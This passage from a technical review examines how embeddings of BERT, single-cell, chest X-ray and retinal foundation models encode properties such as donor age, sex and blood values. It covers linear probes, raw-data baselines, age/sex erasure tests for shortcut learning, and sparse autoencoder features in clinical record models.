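The F1 score may also understate what the embeddings contain. Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023) point out in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* that probes often predict true properties that participants did not list, such as teeth for a cat, and F1 counts these as errors. Chronis and colleagues also found that BERT vectors predicted the three sets of properties about as well as static GloVe vectors did. For single words, then, the direction claim holds up reasonably well, but the properties can be predicted about as well from word associations as from a transformer.

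Researchers still use such regressions to interpret embeddings. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) uses one to convert BERT's last-layer vectors into ratings for the 65 Binder properties and describe how word meanings changed in texts from 1820 to 2020. If a word's predicted pain rating rises over a century, interpreting the change requires knowing how well the regression predicts pain for words it has not seen, not just the average correlation over all properties.

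### Donor age in single blood cells

BERT receives a word only as a token, without the word's listed properties. The input to a single-cell model does contain information about the property being studied, so researchers can compare the embedding with the raw data. *Inflammation-linked aging signals in frozen single-cell foundation models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) makes this comparison for the age of blood donors.

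The data come from single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA molecules from each gene in a single cell to measure how active each gene is. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers that process a cell's genes much as a language model processes words. Geneformer receives the genes ranked by activity, while scGPT also receives the amounts. Both learned to predict missing parts of such data without receiving donor ages. The version of Geneformer in the main analysis turns each cell into 1,152 numbers.

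Kendiukhov sampled 3,000 cells from each of five collections of immune cells from blood. The probe was a logistic regression that assigned each cell to one of four age groups, the quartiles of the donors' ages. The score is balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers in each age group, averaged over the four groups. Random guessing gives 0.25.

### One person's cells on both sides of the split

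Cells from one donor share that person's genes and have often gone through the laboratory together, so splitting cells at random between training and test sets could let a probe identify donors instead of age. In one collection, the 3,000 cells come from 622 donors, or about five each. If a random 80% of the cells went into the training set, the chance that a test cell's donor had none of their other four cells there would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so nearly every test cell would share a donor with a training cell. Kendiukhov instead kept all of a donor's cells in the same set.

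To see how much a random split could have leaked, Kendiukhov trained another probe to identify which of 192 donors a cell came from. It was right 1.6% to 3.9% of the time, against 0.5% by chance, and the correct donor was among its top five guesses 12% of the time, against 2.6% by chance. Even a leak this small could matter, because the age signal is also small: Geneformer's balanced accuracy in this collection was 0.322. If the age probe had also identified the donors of 3.9% of the cells and assigned those cells their donors' age groups, its accuracy would have risen to about 0.35, increasing the margin over chance by more than a third.

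Kendiukhov then used a permutation test to check whether the remaining accuracy could be luck, shuffling the age labels and refitting the probe 25 times for each collection. The shuffled scores averaged 0.25, and 95% of them were below about 0.26 or 0.27, depending on the collection. The real scores were higher in all five collections. The test is coarse, because with only 25 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is about 0.04, but the agreement between collections makes luck an unlikely explanation. The embeddings therefore contain some information about age, though a single cell is only weak evidence of its donor's age. Averaging over many cells per donor might well improve the prediction, as averaging over many minutes did for the wearable sensors.

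### The same probe on raw gene expression

To test whether the model contributed anything, which shuffled labels cannot show, Kendiukhov reduced the raw gene-expression data to 50 principal components, a purely linear summary, and trained the same probe on them with the same split of donors. The table compares this baseline with whichever of the two models did better.

| Collection | Donors | Best model | 50 components of gene expression | Difference |
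|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Immune Diversity Atlas, first version | 504 | 0.337 | 0.353 | −0.016 |
| Asian Immune Diversity Atlas, second version | 622 | 0.322 | 0.384 | −0.062 |
| Allen aging plasma | 225 | 0.289 | 0.347 | −0.059 |
| Allen immune atlas | 108 | 0.285 | 0.302 | −0.017 |
| Yazar | 940 | 0.288 | 0.299 | −0.011 |

The baseline did at least as well as the model in every collection. In the second version of the Asian atlas, the model's margin over chance was about half the baseline's (0.072 against 0.134). Three of the gaps are small, at 1 to 2.5 times the standard deviation of the model's score, so it is safer to call the two about equal there. The five results are not fully independent, because the two versions of the Asian atlas probably share most of their donors.

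The baseline has a slight advantage because, with 3,000 cells, a probe on 50 numbers has less room to overfit than a probe on 1,152, even with a penalty on large weights. Reducing the models' embeddings to 50 components would remove this difference. However, a probe on the 2,000 genes whose activity varied most, with no reduction to components, also scored 0.327 in the second version of the Asian atlas, about the same as Geneformer.

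Geneformer computes a cell's embedding from that cell's gene expression, so the embedding can't contain information about the donor's age that the expression data lacks. At best, the model can make that information easier for a linear probe to read. TabPFN did this for the product a·b, but Geneformer and scGPT did not for age. Their embeddings do have a direction that corresponds to donor age, because the probe predicts the age group of new donors better than chance. But this is not evidence that the models learned about ageing, because a linear probe predicts age at least as well from the expression data.

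A baseline with random weights would have made Geneformer look better. On a smaller sample of 700 cells, the trained Geneformer scored 0.344 and a copy with random weights scored 0.236, no better than guessing, so its training clearly matters. However, a network with random weights can scramble information that was easy to read in its input, which makes it easier to beat than the input itself. Layer 9 of scGPT did not beat even its random copy, scoring 0.276 against 0.278.

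Larger models may do better. On the 700 cells, versions of Geneformer with 10, 104 and 316 million weights scored 0.279, 0.324 and 0.357. The baseline scored 0.384, but on the larger sample, where the largest version scored 0.322. Testing whether larger models close the gap with the baseline would require scoring them all on the same cells.

Simple methods have also done well on other properties of cells. In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) used careful normalisation and linear methods on several tasks commonly used to evaluate such models. These methods matched or came close to the best published results, and they beat the large models on cell types and organisms absent from the training data. They suggest that simple linear representations of gene expression can capture the differences between cell types. If so, researchers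 should compare a high probe score for cell type with a raw-data baseline, just as they should for age.

### Ageing or a different mix of cells?

Older and younger donors have different proportions of each type of immune cell, which could explain part of the age signal. Suppose 60% of young donors' cells are type A, and 40% of old donors' cells are. A probe that answers "young" for type A and "old" for everything else will be right 60% of the time, even if nothing within each type changes with age.

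Kendiukhov tested this on the strongest signal in the study, a group of sparse autoencoder features from Geneformer linked to NF-κB, a protein complex that controls inflammation. Pushing these features in the direction associated with old age raised the predicted age by 0.149 units more than a random push did. Kendiukhov then repeated the whole analysis eight times on new samples of cells, drawn so that every age group had the same mix of cell types. The average effect fell to 0.046, ranging from 0.002 to 0.102. Differences in the mix of cell types therefore account for about two thirds of the original effect. Kendiukhov did not report the comparison with gene expression on matched samples, so it is unclear how much of either method's accuracy comes from recognising cell types.

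The remaining third is uncertain as well. Seven of the eight matched samples passed Kendiukhov's test for a directional effect, in which an "older" push must raise the predicted age, a "younger" push must lower it and a random push must do neither. But when Kendiukhov shuffled the age labels in the original data, 23 of 50 shuffles also passed. The size of the effect is more informative, since only one of the 50 shuffles produced an effect as large as the original 0.149. However, the shuffled effects had a standard deviation of 0.055, so the matched samples' average effect of 0.046 would not stand out among them. A firmer answer would require shuffling the labels on the matched samples.

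Even a large effect would not be evidence that Geneformer uses age, because the probe, not the model, predicts the age. If the probe computes a score w·h and a push adds Δ to the embedding h, the score changes by w·Δ whether or not any later computation in Geneformer depends on that direction. Kendiukhov therefore claims only an association. Testing whether Geneformer uses age would require pushing the embedding at a middle layer and checking whether the genes that Geneformer then predicts change as they do in older donors.

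## Age, sex and blood values in retinal and chest X-ray embeddings

Models can estimate age and sex from a chest X-ray or a photograph of the eye, often accurately, whereas a single blood cell is weak evidence of its donor's age. Most blood values and diseases also vary with age and sex, which complicates any claim that an image's embedding represents a blood value or disease itself.

### Demographics in a frozen X-ray model

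Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, a vision transformer trained to match chest X-rays from a Boston hospital with their written reports, without labels for age, sex or race. They chose 480 X-rays from the same hospital, balanced across demographic groups, and fitted a logistic regression to predict age, sex and race from the frozen model's second-to-last layer. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of chest imaging experience, judged the same properties from the same images.

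The probe's AUC was 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, 0.78 for Black patients and 0.83 for Black women. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. The comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice at the task. Still, the result is good evidence for the direction claim for sex, age and race.

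CheXzero can also make predictions from text by measuring how similar an image's embedding is to the embedding of a sentence, such as one stating that the patient is over 80. This doesn't require fitting a probe, because the sentence's embedding serves as the direction. These predictions were less accurate than the logistic regression's but better than chance for most groups.

CheXzero wrongly classed ill patients as healthy more often if they were female, young or Black. Yang and colleagues suggest that the demographic information in the embeddings might cause this bias. The probe can't confirm that, because it doesn't test whether CheXzero uses that information.

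An embedding can carry more information about age and sex than about the anatomy that doctors care about. In *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information*, Pal, Chellappa and Umair (2025) froze a vision transformer trained on about 300,000 chest X-rays and added a classifier for severe thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, which reached an AUC of 0.82. They then used a small neural network to estimate the mutual information between the embeddings and several properties. Age ranked first and sex second, ahead of the thickness of the heart's walls. Sex ranked this high even though it has only two values, which limits the information an embedding can carry about it to one bit. Mutual information also counts non-linear patterns, so the ranking does not show which properties a linear probe could predict best.

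### Blood values, or age and sex again?

A photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, shows small blood vessels directly, so researchers have tried to predict blood pressure and blood chemistry from such photographs. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (Gerrits, Elen and colleagues, 2020) used four photographs from each of 3,000 people in the Qatar Biobank. The researchers trained a convolutional network for each property instead of fitting linear probes to one frozen model, so their results are better evidence of what the images contain than of what a general embedding contains.

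The table gives R² on people outside the training set. The networks for women and men had less training data than the full network, so the fairest comparison is with a network trained on a random half of the data.

| Property | All training data | Random half | Women only | Men only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
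| Diastolic blood pressure | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| HbA1c (average blood sugar over recent months) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Relative fat mass | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Testosterone | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Testosterone has the highest R² of any property except age, but its R² falls to nearly zero when measured within one sex. The network had mostly learned to distinguish men from women, and men have much more testosterone. A probe on Llama-2 could similarly reach a high R² for latitude just by sorting places into countries.

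As a baseline, Gerrits and colleagues fitted a linear regression that used only age and sex. Predictions from the images were more accurate than this baseline for blood pressure, HbA1c, body mass index and total cholesterol, but less accurate for everything else, including testosterone, relative fat mass and the other blood fats. The improvement for total cholesterol means little, because no blood fat had an R² above 0.05.

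This comparison shows that the photographs contain some information about blood pressure and HbA1c beyond age and sex, but how much is less clear. The average error for systolic pressure was 9.0 mmHg, compared with about 12 mmHg for guessing the mean for everyone, if the readings were normally distributed. Among people over 50, R² fell to 0.04 for systolic pressure and 0.06 for HbA1c. A narrower age range leaves less variation to explain, but the three younger groups also had narrow ranges, and their R² for systolic pressure was between 0.23 and 0.30.

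Later work has mostly repeated this pattern, predicting age accurately and blood values moderately well or poorly. *Cardiometabolic biomarker prediction based on retinal fundus image* extended the Qatar study to 5,653 people and 19 properties, and raised the R² for age to 0.93, but blood pressure remained only moderately predictable. In *The German National Cohort*, seven networks, including two transformers, performed similarly, predicting age with an average error of about 3 years and systolic pressure with an error of 10.8 to 11.4 mmHg.

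HbA1c has been difficult to predict from retinal images. *Explainable Multi-Task Retinal Imaging Reveals Microvascular Signals for Systemic Risk Stratification* (2026), a pilot study, found some signal for kidney abnormalities but had only limited success classifying HbA1c. All its participants had type 2 diabetes, so a network could not do well just by separating diabetic from healthy people.

*Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReVision, a vision transformer trained on 485,980 retinal photographs and the matching reports from Chinese hospitals. When it predicted 17 values in the UK Biobank, the correlations with the actual values were above 0.5 for age, blood pressure and blood-cell measurements, and lower for metabolic values. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.25.

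For predictions about general health, Guo and colleagues trained a version of the model with an extra penalty of (w·h − age)², where h is the embedding and w is a set of learned weights. They added a similar penalty for sex. The direction claim for age is therefore true of this version partly because its training rewarded a linear age direction. The sex penalty also makes the blood-cell results harder to interpret. Men tend to have more haemoglobin than women, so an embedding that encodes sex will predict haemoglobin to some extent even if it contains nothing else about the blood.

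Basic patient data can also improve predictions made from a retinal photograph. The review *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health* describes a model by Mitani and colleagues that detected anaemia with an AUC of 0.74 from photographs alone. Adding age, sex, ethnicity and blood pressure raised the AUC to 0.88.

Even age predictions can lose accuracy in a new population. In *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* (2026), Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues fine-tuned RETFound, a transformer for retinal images, to predict the ages of 71,343 people in the UK Biobank. The average error was 2.85 years and R² was 0.80. On people from Rotterdam, the error rose to 3.35 years and R² fell to 0.66, mainly because the model consistently underestimated their ages. HealthDay's *AI model of retinal age can predict clinical aging* (2026) reports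 that a Japanese model's error rose more, from 2.78 to 8.63 years, in one of two outside groups.

Trofimova and colleagues also compared the 1,024 dimensions of RETFound's embedding with measurements of the blood vessels in the photographs. Most dimensions correlated with vessel density and the number of branching points, with average absolute correlations of 0.26 to 0.34. Information about the vessels is therefore spread over much of the embedding, which does not support a coordinate claim.

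### Removing age and sex from the embedding

The comparison with a regression on age and sex tests whether an image adds any information beyond those two facts. Erasure measures how much worse a diagnosis becomes when age and sex are removed from the embedding. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) applies erasure mainly to glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve and is much more common in old age.

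The procedure starts with a frozen model and a logistic regression that predicts the disease. Sharma then computes two directions from the training patients:

d_age = (mean embedding at age 60 or over) − (mean embedding under 60)

d_sex = (mean embedding of one sex) − (mean embedding of the other)

Sharma makes the age and sex directions perpendicular and erases both by subtracting each embedding's components along them. In the training data, older and younger patients then have the same average embedding, and so do men and women. As a result, a linear probe for either property can do no better than if it ignored the embedding. Sharma retrains the disease classifier on the altered embeddings and uses the change in its AUC to measure how much the erasure affects disease classification.

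Removing the direction of an age probe's weights from the embeddings would not work as well as removing the difference of means. In the earlier example of an embedding (a + b, b), where a is age and b is blood pressure, removing the probe direction (1, −1) leaves only a multiple of a + 2b, from which a new probe can still partly predict age. Removing the difference of means, (1, 0), leaves only b.

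A split at 60 doesn't capture everything about age. On one of Sharma's datasets, a linear probe for exact age had an R² of 0.65 before this projection and still had 0.19 after it. Sharma therefore repeats the erasure with LEACE, a method Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. LEACE removes all covariance between the embeddings and exact age while changing the embeddings as little as possible. It reduced the probe's R² to zero.

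Deleting any two directions might slightly damage a classifier. To measure this, Sharma gives each patient the age and sex of another randomly chosen patient, computes the two directions from these shuffled values, and erases those directions instead.

### Shortcut or overlap?

If erasing age makes the diagnosis less accurate, the classifier may have been using age as a shortcut, classifying older-looking eyes as diseased because most patients with the disease were old. But glaucoma and ageing both alter the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, so removing the age direction may also remove real signs of the disease. Sharma calls this an overlap.

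The difference matters because a model that uses age as a shortcut would flag healthy older people as ill. *OphMAE* (2026), which presents another model for eye images, reports that false positives were often more common in patients aged 75 or over than in those aged 45 to 64, with one of the largest gaps for glaucoma. A shortcut could explain this pattern, but so could other changes in older eyes that make the images harder to interpret.

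An invented example shows why the drop in a classifier's performance after erasure can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose the classifier uses only an eye's value along the age direction, expressed in years. The six eyes have the same values in both cases, but their owners' true ages differ between the cases.

| Eye | Value along the age direction | True age, shortcut | True age, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
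| Glaucoma 1 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Glaucoma 2 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| Glaucoma 3 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Healthy 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Healthy 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Healthy 3 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

In the shortcut case, the eyes look their true age, and the people with glaucoma happen to be older. In the overlap case, the two groups have the same ages, but glaucoma makes an eye look ten years older. In both cases, the classifier's AUC is 0.78, and erasure reduces it to 0.50.

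If we match each glaucoma eye with a healthy eye from someone of the same age, the shortcut case has two pairs, at ages 60 and 70. The two groups have identical values in these four eyes, so the AUC is already 0.50 and erasure does not lower it. The overlap case has three pairs, the AUC is still 0.78, and erasure still lowers it by 0.28.

Sharma's matched test uses the same idea. It pairs each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years, then repeats the training and the erasure on these patients alone. Sharma subtracts the average change in AUC for 20 sets of shuffled ages and sexes from the change for the real ones, and calls the difference the excess. A clearly negative excess suggests an overlap. Since one set of pairs could give an unusual result by chance, Sharma averages the excess over 20 random matchings.

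### Twelve diagnoses before and after matching

Sharma tested six models, three on each kind of image. The retinal photographs came from ODIR-5K (6,713 eyes, 316 with glaucoma) and PAPILA (420 eyes, 87 with glaucoma). The chest X-rays came from a public collection of the US National Institutes of Health, and the task was to detect an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. RETFound, the DINOv2 models and RAD-DINO (a version of DINOv2 adapted to chest X-rays) are transformers, while Dual-IFM is a convolutional network.

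| Diagnosis | Model | Change in AUC after erasure, all patients | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | RETFound | −0.022 | −0.008 | −0.0003 |
| | DINOv2 | −0.008 | +0.001 | −0.0009 |
| | Dual-IFM | −0.021 | −0.003 | +0.0005 |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | RETFound | −0.057 | +0.017 | not run |
| | DINOv2 | −0.090 | +0.003 | not run |
| | Dual-IFM | −0.032 | +0.010 | not run |
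| Enlarged heart | RAD-DINO | −0.016 | −0.002 | +0.0005 |
| | DINOv2-B | −0.026 | −0.006 | 0.0000 |
| | DINOv2-L | −0.023 | −0.008 | −0.0002 |
| Fluid around the lungs | RAD-DINO | −0.013 | 0.000 | +0.0004 |
| | DINOv2-B | −0.022 | 0.000 | −0.0004 |
| | DINOv2-L | −0.016 | 0.000 | +0.0003 |

Erasing age and sex lowers the AUC in all 12 settings, and in each it lowers the AUC more than erasing shuffled ages and sexes does. The drops are largest on PAPILA, where LEACE raises the maximum drop from 0.090 to 0.124. Age is an unusually good shortcut in that dataset because only 6% to 7% of the eyes from people under 60 have glaucoma, compared with 42% to 47% of those from people 70 or over.

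Matching on age removes the drop in performance on PAPILA, although there were only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well. The classifiers still had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80 on these pairs, so the embeddings contain information about glaucoma that does not depend on age.

In four other settings, matching on age alone leaves a small but consistent performance loss: RETFound on ODIR-5K and all three models for an enlarged heart. Matching on sex as well reduces the loss, which a researcher might otherwise have attributed to biology, to almost nothing. This also explains why, when Sharma split the ODIR-5K patients into three age bands, most of RETFound's loss (0.018 of 0.022) arose within the bands, where a pure age shortcut should have had little effect.

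The amount of information about age in an embedding did not predict how much performance fell when age was erased. On PAPILA, a linear probe for age had an R² of 0.65 with RETFound and 0.34 with DINOv2, but erasure reduced DINOv2's performance more. A disease can also be strongly related to age without the classifier relying on age to detect it. On ODIR-5K, age and sex alone predicted cataract with an AUC of 0.725, yet the models still detected it with an AUC of about 0.96 among people of the same age, and erasure then caused no measurable loss in performance.

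### Could the test have missed an overlap?

Sharma checked the test on cases with known answers. To strengthen the age shortcut in ODIR-5K, Sharma chose younger healthy patients, which widened the age gap between the groups from 5.3 to 9.3 years. For RETFound, this nearly doubled the performance loss from erasure, from 0.030 to 0.058, but the excess after age matching barely changed (−0.006 and −0.005), so the stronger shortcut had little effect on the test result.

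Sharma then created an artificial overlap by moving the embeddings of diseased patients along the age direction, regardless of their true age. Sharma measured the move in standard deviations of the values along that direction.

| Embeddings | Move | Change in AUC, all patients | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound, glaucoma on ODIR-5K | 0 | −0.022 | +0.001 |
| | 0.25 | −0.081 | −0.004 |
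| | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.007 |
| DINOv2-L, enlarged heart | 0 | −0.023 | 0.000 |
| | 0.25 | −0.048 | −0.010 |
| | 0.5 | −0.075 | −0.024 |

Sharma also tried the test on invented disease labels that depended on age but had no overlap with it. The test wrongly detected an overlap in three of six trials with DINOv2 and in none of six with RETFound. These false excesses reached 0.005, so Sharma treats any smaller excess as undetectable. With the real disease labels, every excess after matching on both age and sex is within 0.001 of zero.

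Sharma concludes that a shortcut is the best explanation in all 12 settings. The artificial overlaps suggest this conclusion is stronger for hearts than for eyes. For an enlarged heart, a move of 0.25 added 0.025 to the cost, about as much as the real cost, and produced an excess of 0.010, so an overlap large enough to explain the real cost should have been visible. For glaucoma on ODIR-5K, the same move added 0.059, far more than the real cost of 0.022, but the excess was only 0.004. An overlap that fully explained the real cost could therefore have been too small to detect.

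Sharma attributes the weak response to the classifier, which can rebuild much of the erased signal from other directions that correlate with it. Another possible cause is that the test recomputes the age direction from the matched patients. With only 316 pairs, the new direction may differ from the one Sharma moved the embeddings along, so erasing it would leave part of the artificial signal. This would fit the stronger response for the heart, which had 1,494 pairs. PAPILA had just 79 pairs and no artificial overlap of its own, so its results are the weakest evidence on whether an overlap exists.

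There is independent evidence for some overlap. Trofimova and colleagues subtracted each person's true age from the age that RETFound predicted, then adjusted this gap for age and other background variables. People with a history of glaucoma tended to have retinas that looked older than expected, as did people with higher HbA1c and systolic pressure. The associations with blood and body measurements were small, with a difference of one standard deviation in the adjusted gap corresponding to a change of at most 0.09 standard deviations in any of them. The gap was also associated with a gene for eye pigmentation, so it doesn't reflect ageing alone. But if glaucoma makes an eye look even slightly older, both shortcut and overlap could contribute to the drop in performance on ODIR-5K.

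Photograph quality may be part of the shortcut. Sharma asked an ophthalmologist to examine healthy PAPILA eyes without knowing their ages or glaucoma scores. The ten eyes with the highest scores came from people who were on average 15 years older than those with the ten lowest. The two groups had similar cup-to-disc ratios, a measure of the hollow in the optic disc that usually grows in glaucoma. But among the photographs rated for quality, five of the eight in the high-scoring group were fair or poor, compared with none of the nine in the low-scoring group. The classifier could be responding to haze, which is more common in older eyes. Matching on age would also remove most of that effect.

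### Age after erasure

The embedding can still contain information about age after a successful linear erasure. Suppose younger people all have a value of 0 in some dimension, while half of the older people have −1 and half have 1. Both groups average 0, so a linear probe finds nothing, but a network that can square the value separates them perfectly.

Sharma found that linear probes for age 60 or over had an AUC of 0.44 to 0.49 after either kind of erasure, but a network with one hidden layer did much better. With RETFound on ODIR-5K, the network's AUC was 0.722 before erasure, 0.715 after the projection and 0.721 after LEACE, so erasure barely affected its ability to detect age. On PAPILA, the same kind of network's AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.801 after the projection and 0.774 after LEACE. If a hospital erased age from an embedding and then trained a non-linear classifier on it, the classifier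 could therefore still use age as a shortcut.

Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder on RETFound's embeddings of ODIR-5K. Feature 5258 was the autoencoder's best predictor of age on that dataset. On PAPILA, where most people with glaucoma are old, the same feature was one of the five best predictors of glaucoma. A researcher who had seen only PAPILA could easily have labelled it a glaucoma feature.

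Features that predict more than one property are common in these embeddings. Of the 20 RETFound features that best predicted glaucoma on ODIR-5K, seven were also among the 20 that best predicted age, compared with about 0.3 expected by chance. Sharma doesn't count this as evidence that the diagnosis depends on age, because a feature can respond to both properties without such a dependence. Nine of the ten strongest glaucoma features on ODIR-5K also predicted the disease in the same direction on PAPILA.

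In all of these erasure experiments, Sharma trained a classifier on the embeddings and retrained it after each erasure. RETFound itself was not trained to diagnose glaucoma, so the results can't show that its own computation uses age. The shortcut comes from the classifier and the patient data it was trained on, which is why erasing age from the same model's embeddings lowers performance a lot on PAPILA but only a little on ODIR-5K.

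Fine-tuning comes closer to testing a model's own output. Sharma trained the last four of RETFound's 24 layers, together with a new output layer, to detect glaucoma. On PAPILA, the AUC hardly changed (0.826 before, 0.827 to 0.837 after), but among healthy eyes, the correlation between the glaucoma score and age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.91, and the improvement held among people of the same age. The datasets differ in size and in the link between age and disease, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

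The correlation still doesn't show that the fine-tuned model uses the age direction to compute its score. Testing that would require an intervention inside the model. CheXzero would suit such a test because it can diagnose a disease by comparing an image with a sentence, without a retrained classifier. If shifting an X-ray's embedding towards younger ages made the model more likely to classify an ill patient as healthy, that would support both the claim that the model uses the age direction and Yang and colleagues' explanation of the bias.

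## Sparse features from models of patient records and medical images

A probe can only test for a property that researchers have already named and recorded. If an embedding's original dimensions have no clear meaning, researchers can also learn new dimensions from the embeddings and then work out what each one represents. Independent component analysis does this with at most as many axes as the embedding has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder learns many more features but lets only a few be active at once. Sharma's RETFound feature, which predicted age in one dataset and glaucoma in another, came from a sparse autoencoder. Four studies from 2026 apply the method to patient records and medical scans.

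### Rewriting an embedding with a few active features

The common top-k version consists of two equations. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, use it on a model of hospital records:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc, K)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first equation turns the embedding h into one score per feature, keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec, each of which is the direction for one feature. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants, without labels, to minimise the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖². In this study h has 384 numbers, z has 3,072, and K is 16.

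A small invented example has two-dimensional embeddings and three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). K is 1, both constants are zero, and each feature's score is the dot product of its direction with the embedding.

| Patient | Embedding | Scores of the three features | After TopK | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 | 0, 0, 2.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 |
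| B | (1.5, 0.2) | 1.5, 0.2, 1.06 | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.04 |
| C | (0.1, 1.4) | 0.1, 1.4, 1.18 | 0, 1.4, 0 | (0, 1.4) | 0.01 |

Patients A and C have similar values in dimension 2, but a different feature is active in each. The training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few active features, so it doesn't guarantee that any feature corresponds to something a person could name.

To check a feature against recorded labels, researchers usually pick a threshold, count the feature as active above it, and compare the active cases with the labeled ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.15 to compare features with known protein-binding sites in DNA. Suppose a feature is active at 50 events in a set of patient records, 40 of those events are heart failure diagnoses, and the records contain 100 such diagnoses.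 The feature's precision is 40/50, or 0.8, and its recall is 40/100, or 0.4. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), which is 0.53.

### From single codes to groups of codes

Sainsbury and colleagues studied FlatASCEND, a transformer with 14.5 million weights that predicts the next event in a patient's record. A single code represents each event, such as a metformin prescription or a blood-sugar result in the fourth of five bands. They trained a separate autoencoder at each of ten points in the model, from the input (layer 0) to the output (layer 9). The table describes the features they found in INSPECT, a set of records from about 19,000 outpatients.

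| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that respond to a single code | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of codes per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one category of code | 85.3% | 4.4% |

The layer 0 figures are unsurprising because the input contains little besides the codes. By layer 6, attention has added information from the rest of the record, but 92.2% of features there still draw more than half of their activations from one category, such as laboratory results or medicines. In a second dataset, MIMIC-IV, feature 2187 responds mainly to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, and also to a high white-cell count. It predicted death better than any other single feature.

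Sainsbury and colleagues describe the change as a progression from codes to clinical concepts. That may be right for feature 2187, but a feature that responds to 30 codes could also be polysemantic, and counting codes can't distinguish between these explanations. The features are also unstable. When the researchers trained the layer 6 autoencoder three times from different random starts, only 21% of its features had a close match in every run.

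### Predicting death from sparse features

If sparse features isolate clinical concepts, a simple classifier might predict outcomes better from them than from the original embeddings. To test this, Sainsbury and colleagues averaged each patient's layer 6 features over the record and fitted a logistic regression to predict death. They did the same with the original embeddings and with plain counts of the codes.

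Events near the end of a hospital stay, such as an order for comfort care, can reveal that the patient is dying. The results in the first three rows of the table are therefore based on only the early part of the record, and those in the last three are based on all of it.

| Dataset | Part of the record used | Sparse features, AUC | Original embeddings, AUC | Code counts, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
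| eICU-CRD (intensive care) | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| INSPECT (outpatients) | One year, for deaths within three years | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| eICU-CRD | All | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| MIMIC-IV | All | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| INSPECT | All | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |

The sparse features perform best on all three datasets when the whole record is used. With only the early part, they perform about as well as the original embeddings on eICU-CRD, where the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. On the other two datasets, they perform worse than both the original embeddings and simple code counts, although INSPECT's figures are imprecise because it had only 41 deaths in this test.

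The reversal probably comes from the averaging. A feature that is active at one informative event remains visible in a patient's average, but in the original embeddings that event blends with hundreds of others. Sparse features therefore help most when a few late events reveal the outcome. The paper mentions removing the code for death from the counts but doesn't mention removing it from the other two inputs. If the code stayed in, a single feature could detect it, which would explain an AUC of 0.998.

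Sparse features also predicted length of stay much worse than the original embeddings on INSPECT, with an R² of 0.133 against 0.673. Raising K from 16 to 128 lowered the R² to −0.152. Sainsbury and colleagues take this as a sign that sparse features specialise in discrete events. But an autoencoder with more active features keeps more of the information in the embedding, so the fall in R² on test patients looks more like overfitting by the regression.

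They also tested the use claim. Warfarin, a blood thinner, raises a clotting measure called INR, and the records that FlatASCEND generates show this effect. If z′ is z with the features for high INR set to zero, the researchers changed the embedding to

h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z).

This doesn't change the part of h that the autoencoder can't reconstruct. In three of four experiments, removing these features changed warfarin's effect by more than removing random features did on average. But all four changes were within the range for random features, so the experiments don't establish that the model uses the features being tested.

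### One test for numbered dimensions and learned features

In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) compared learned features with individual numbered dimensions, which the work above does not do. They trained a small transformer, with two layers and 256-dimensional embeddings, to fill in hidden diagnoses in the histories of 502,383 UK Biobank participants. Their autoencoder learned 4,096 features per layer. It replaces TopK with a learned threshold for each feature, so the number of active features varies, averaging 15 in one layer and 21 in the other.

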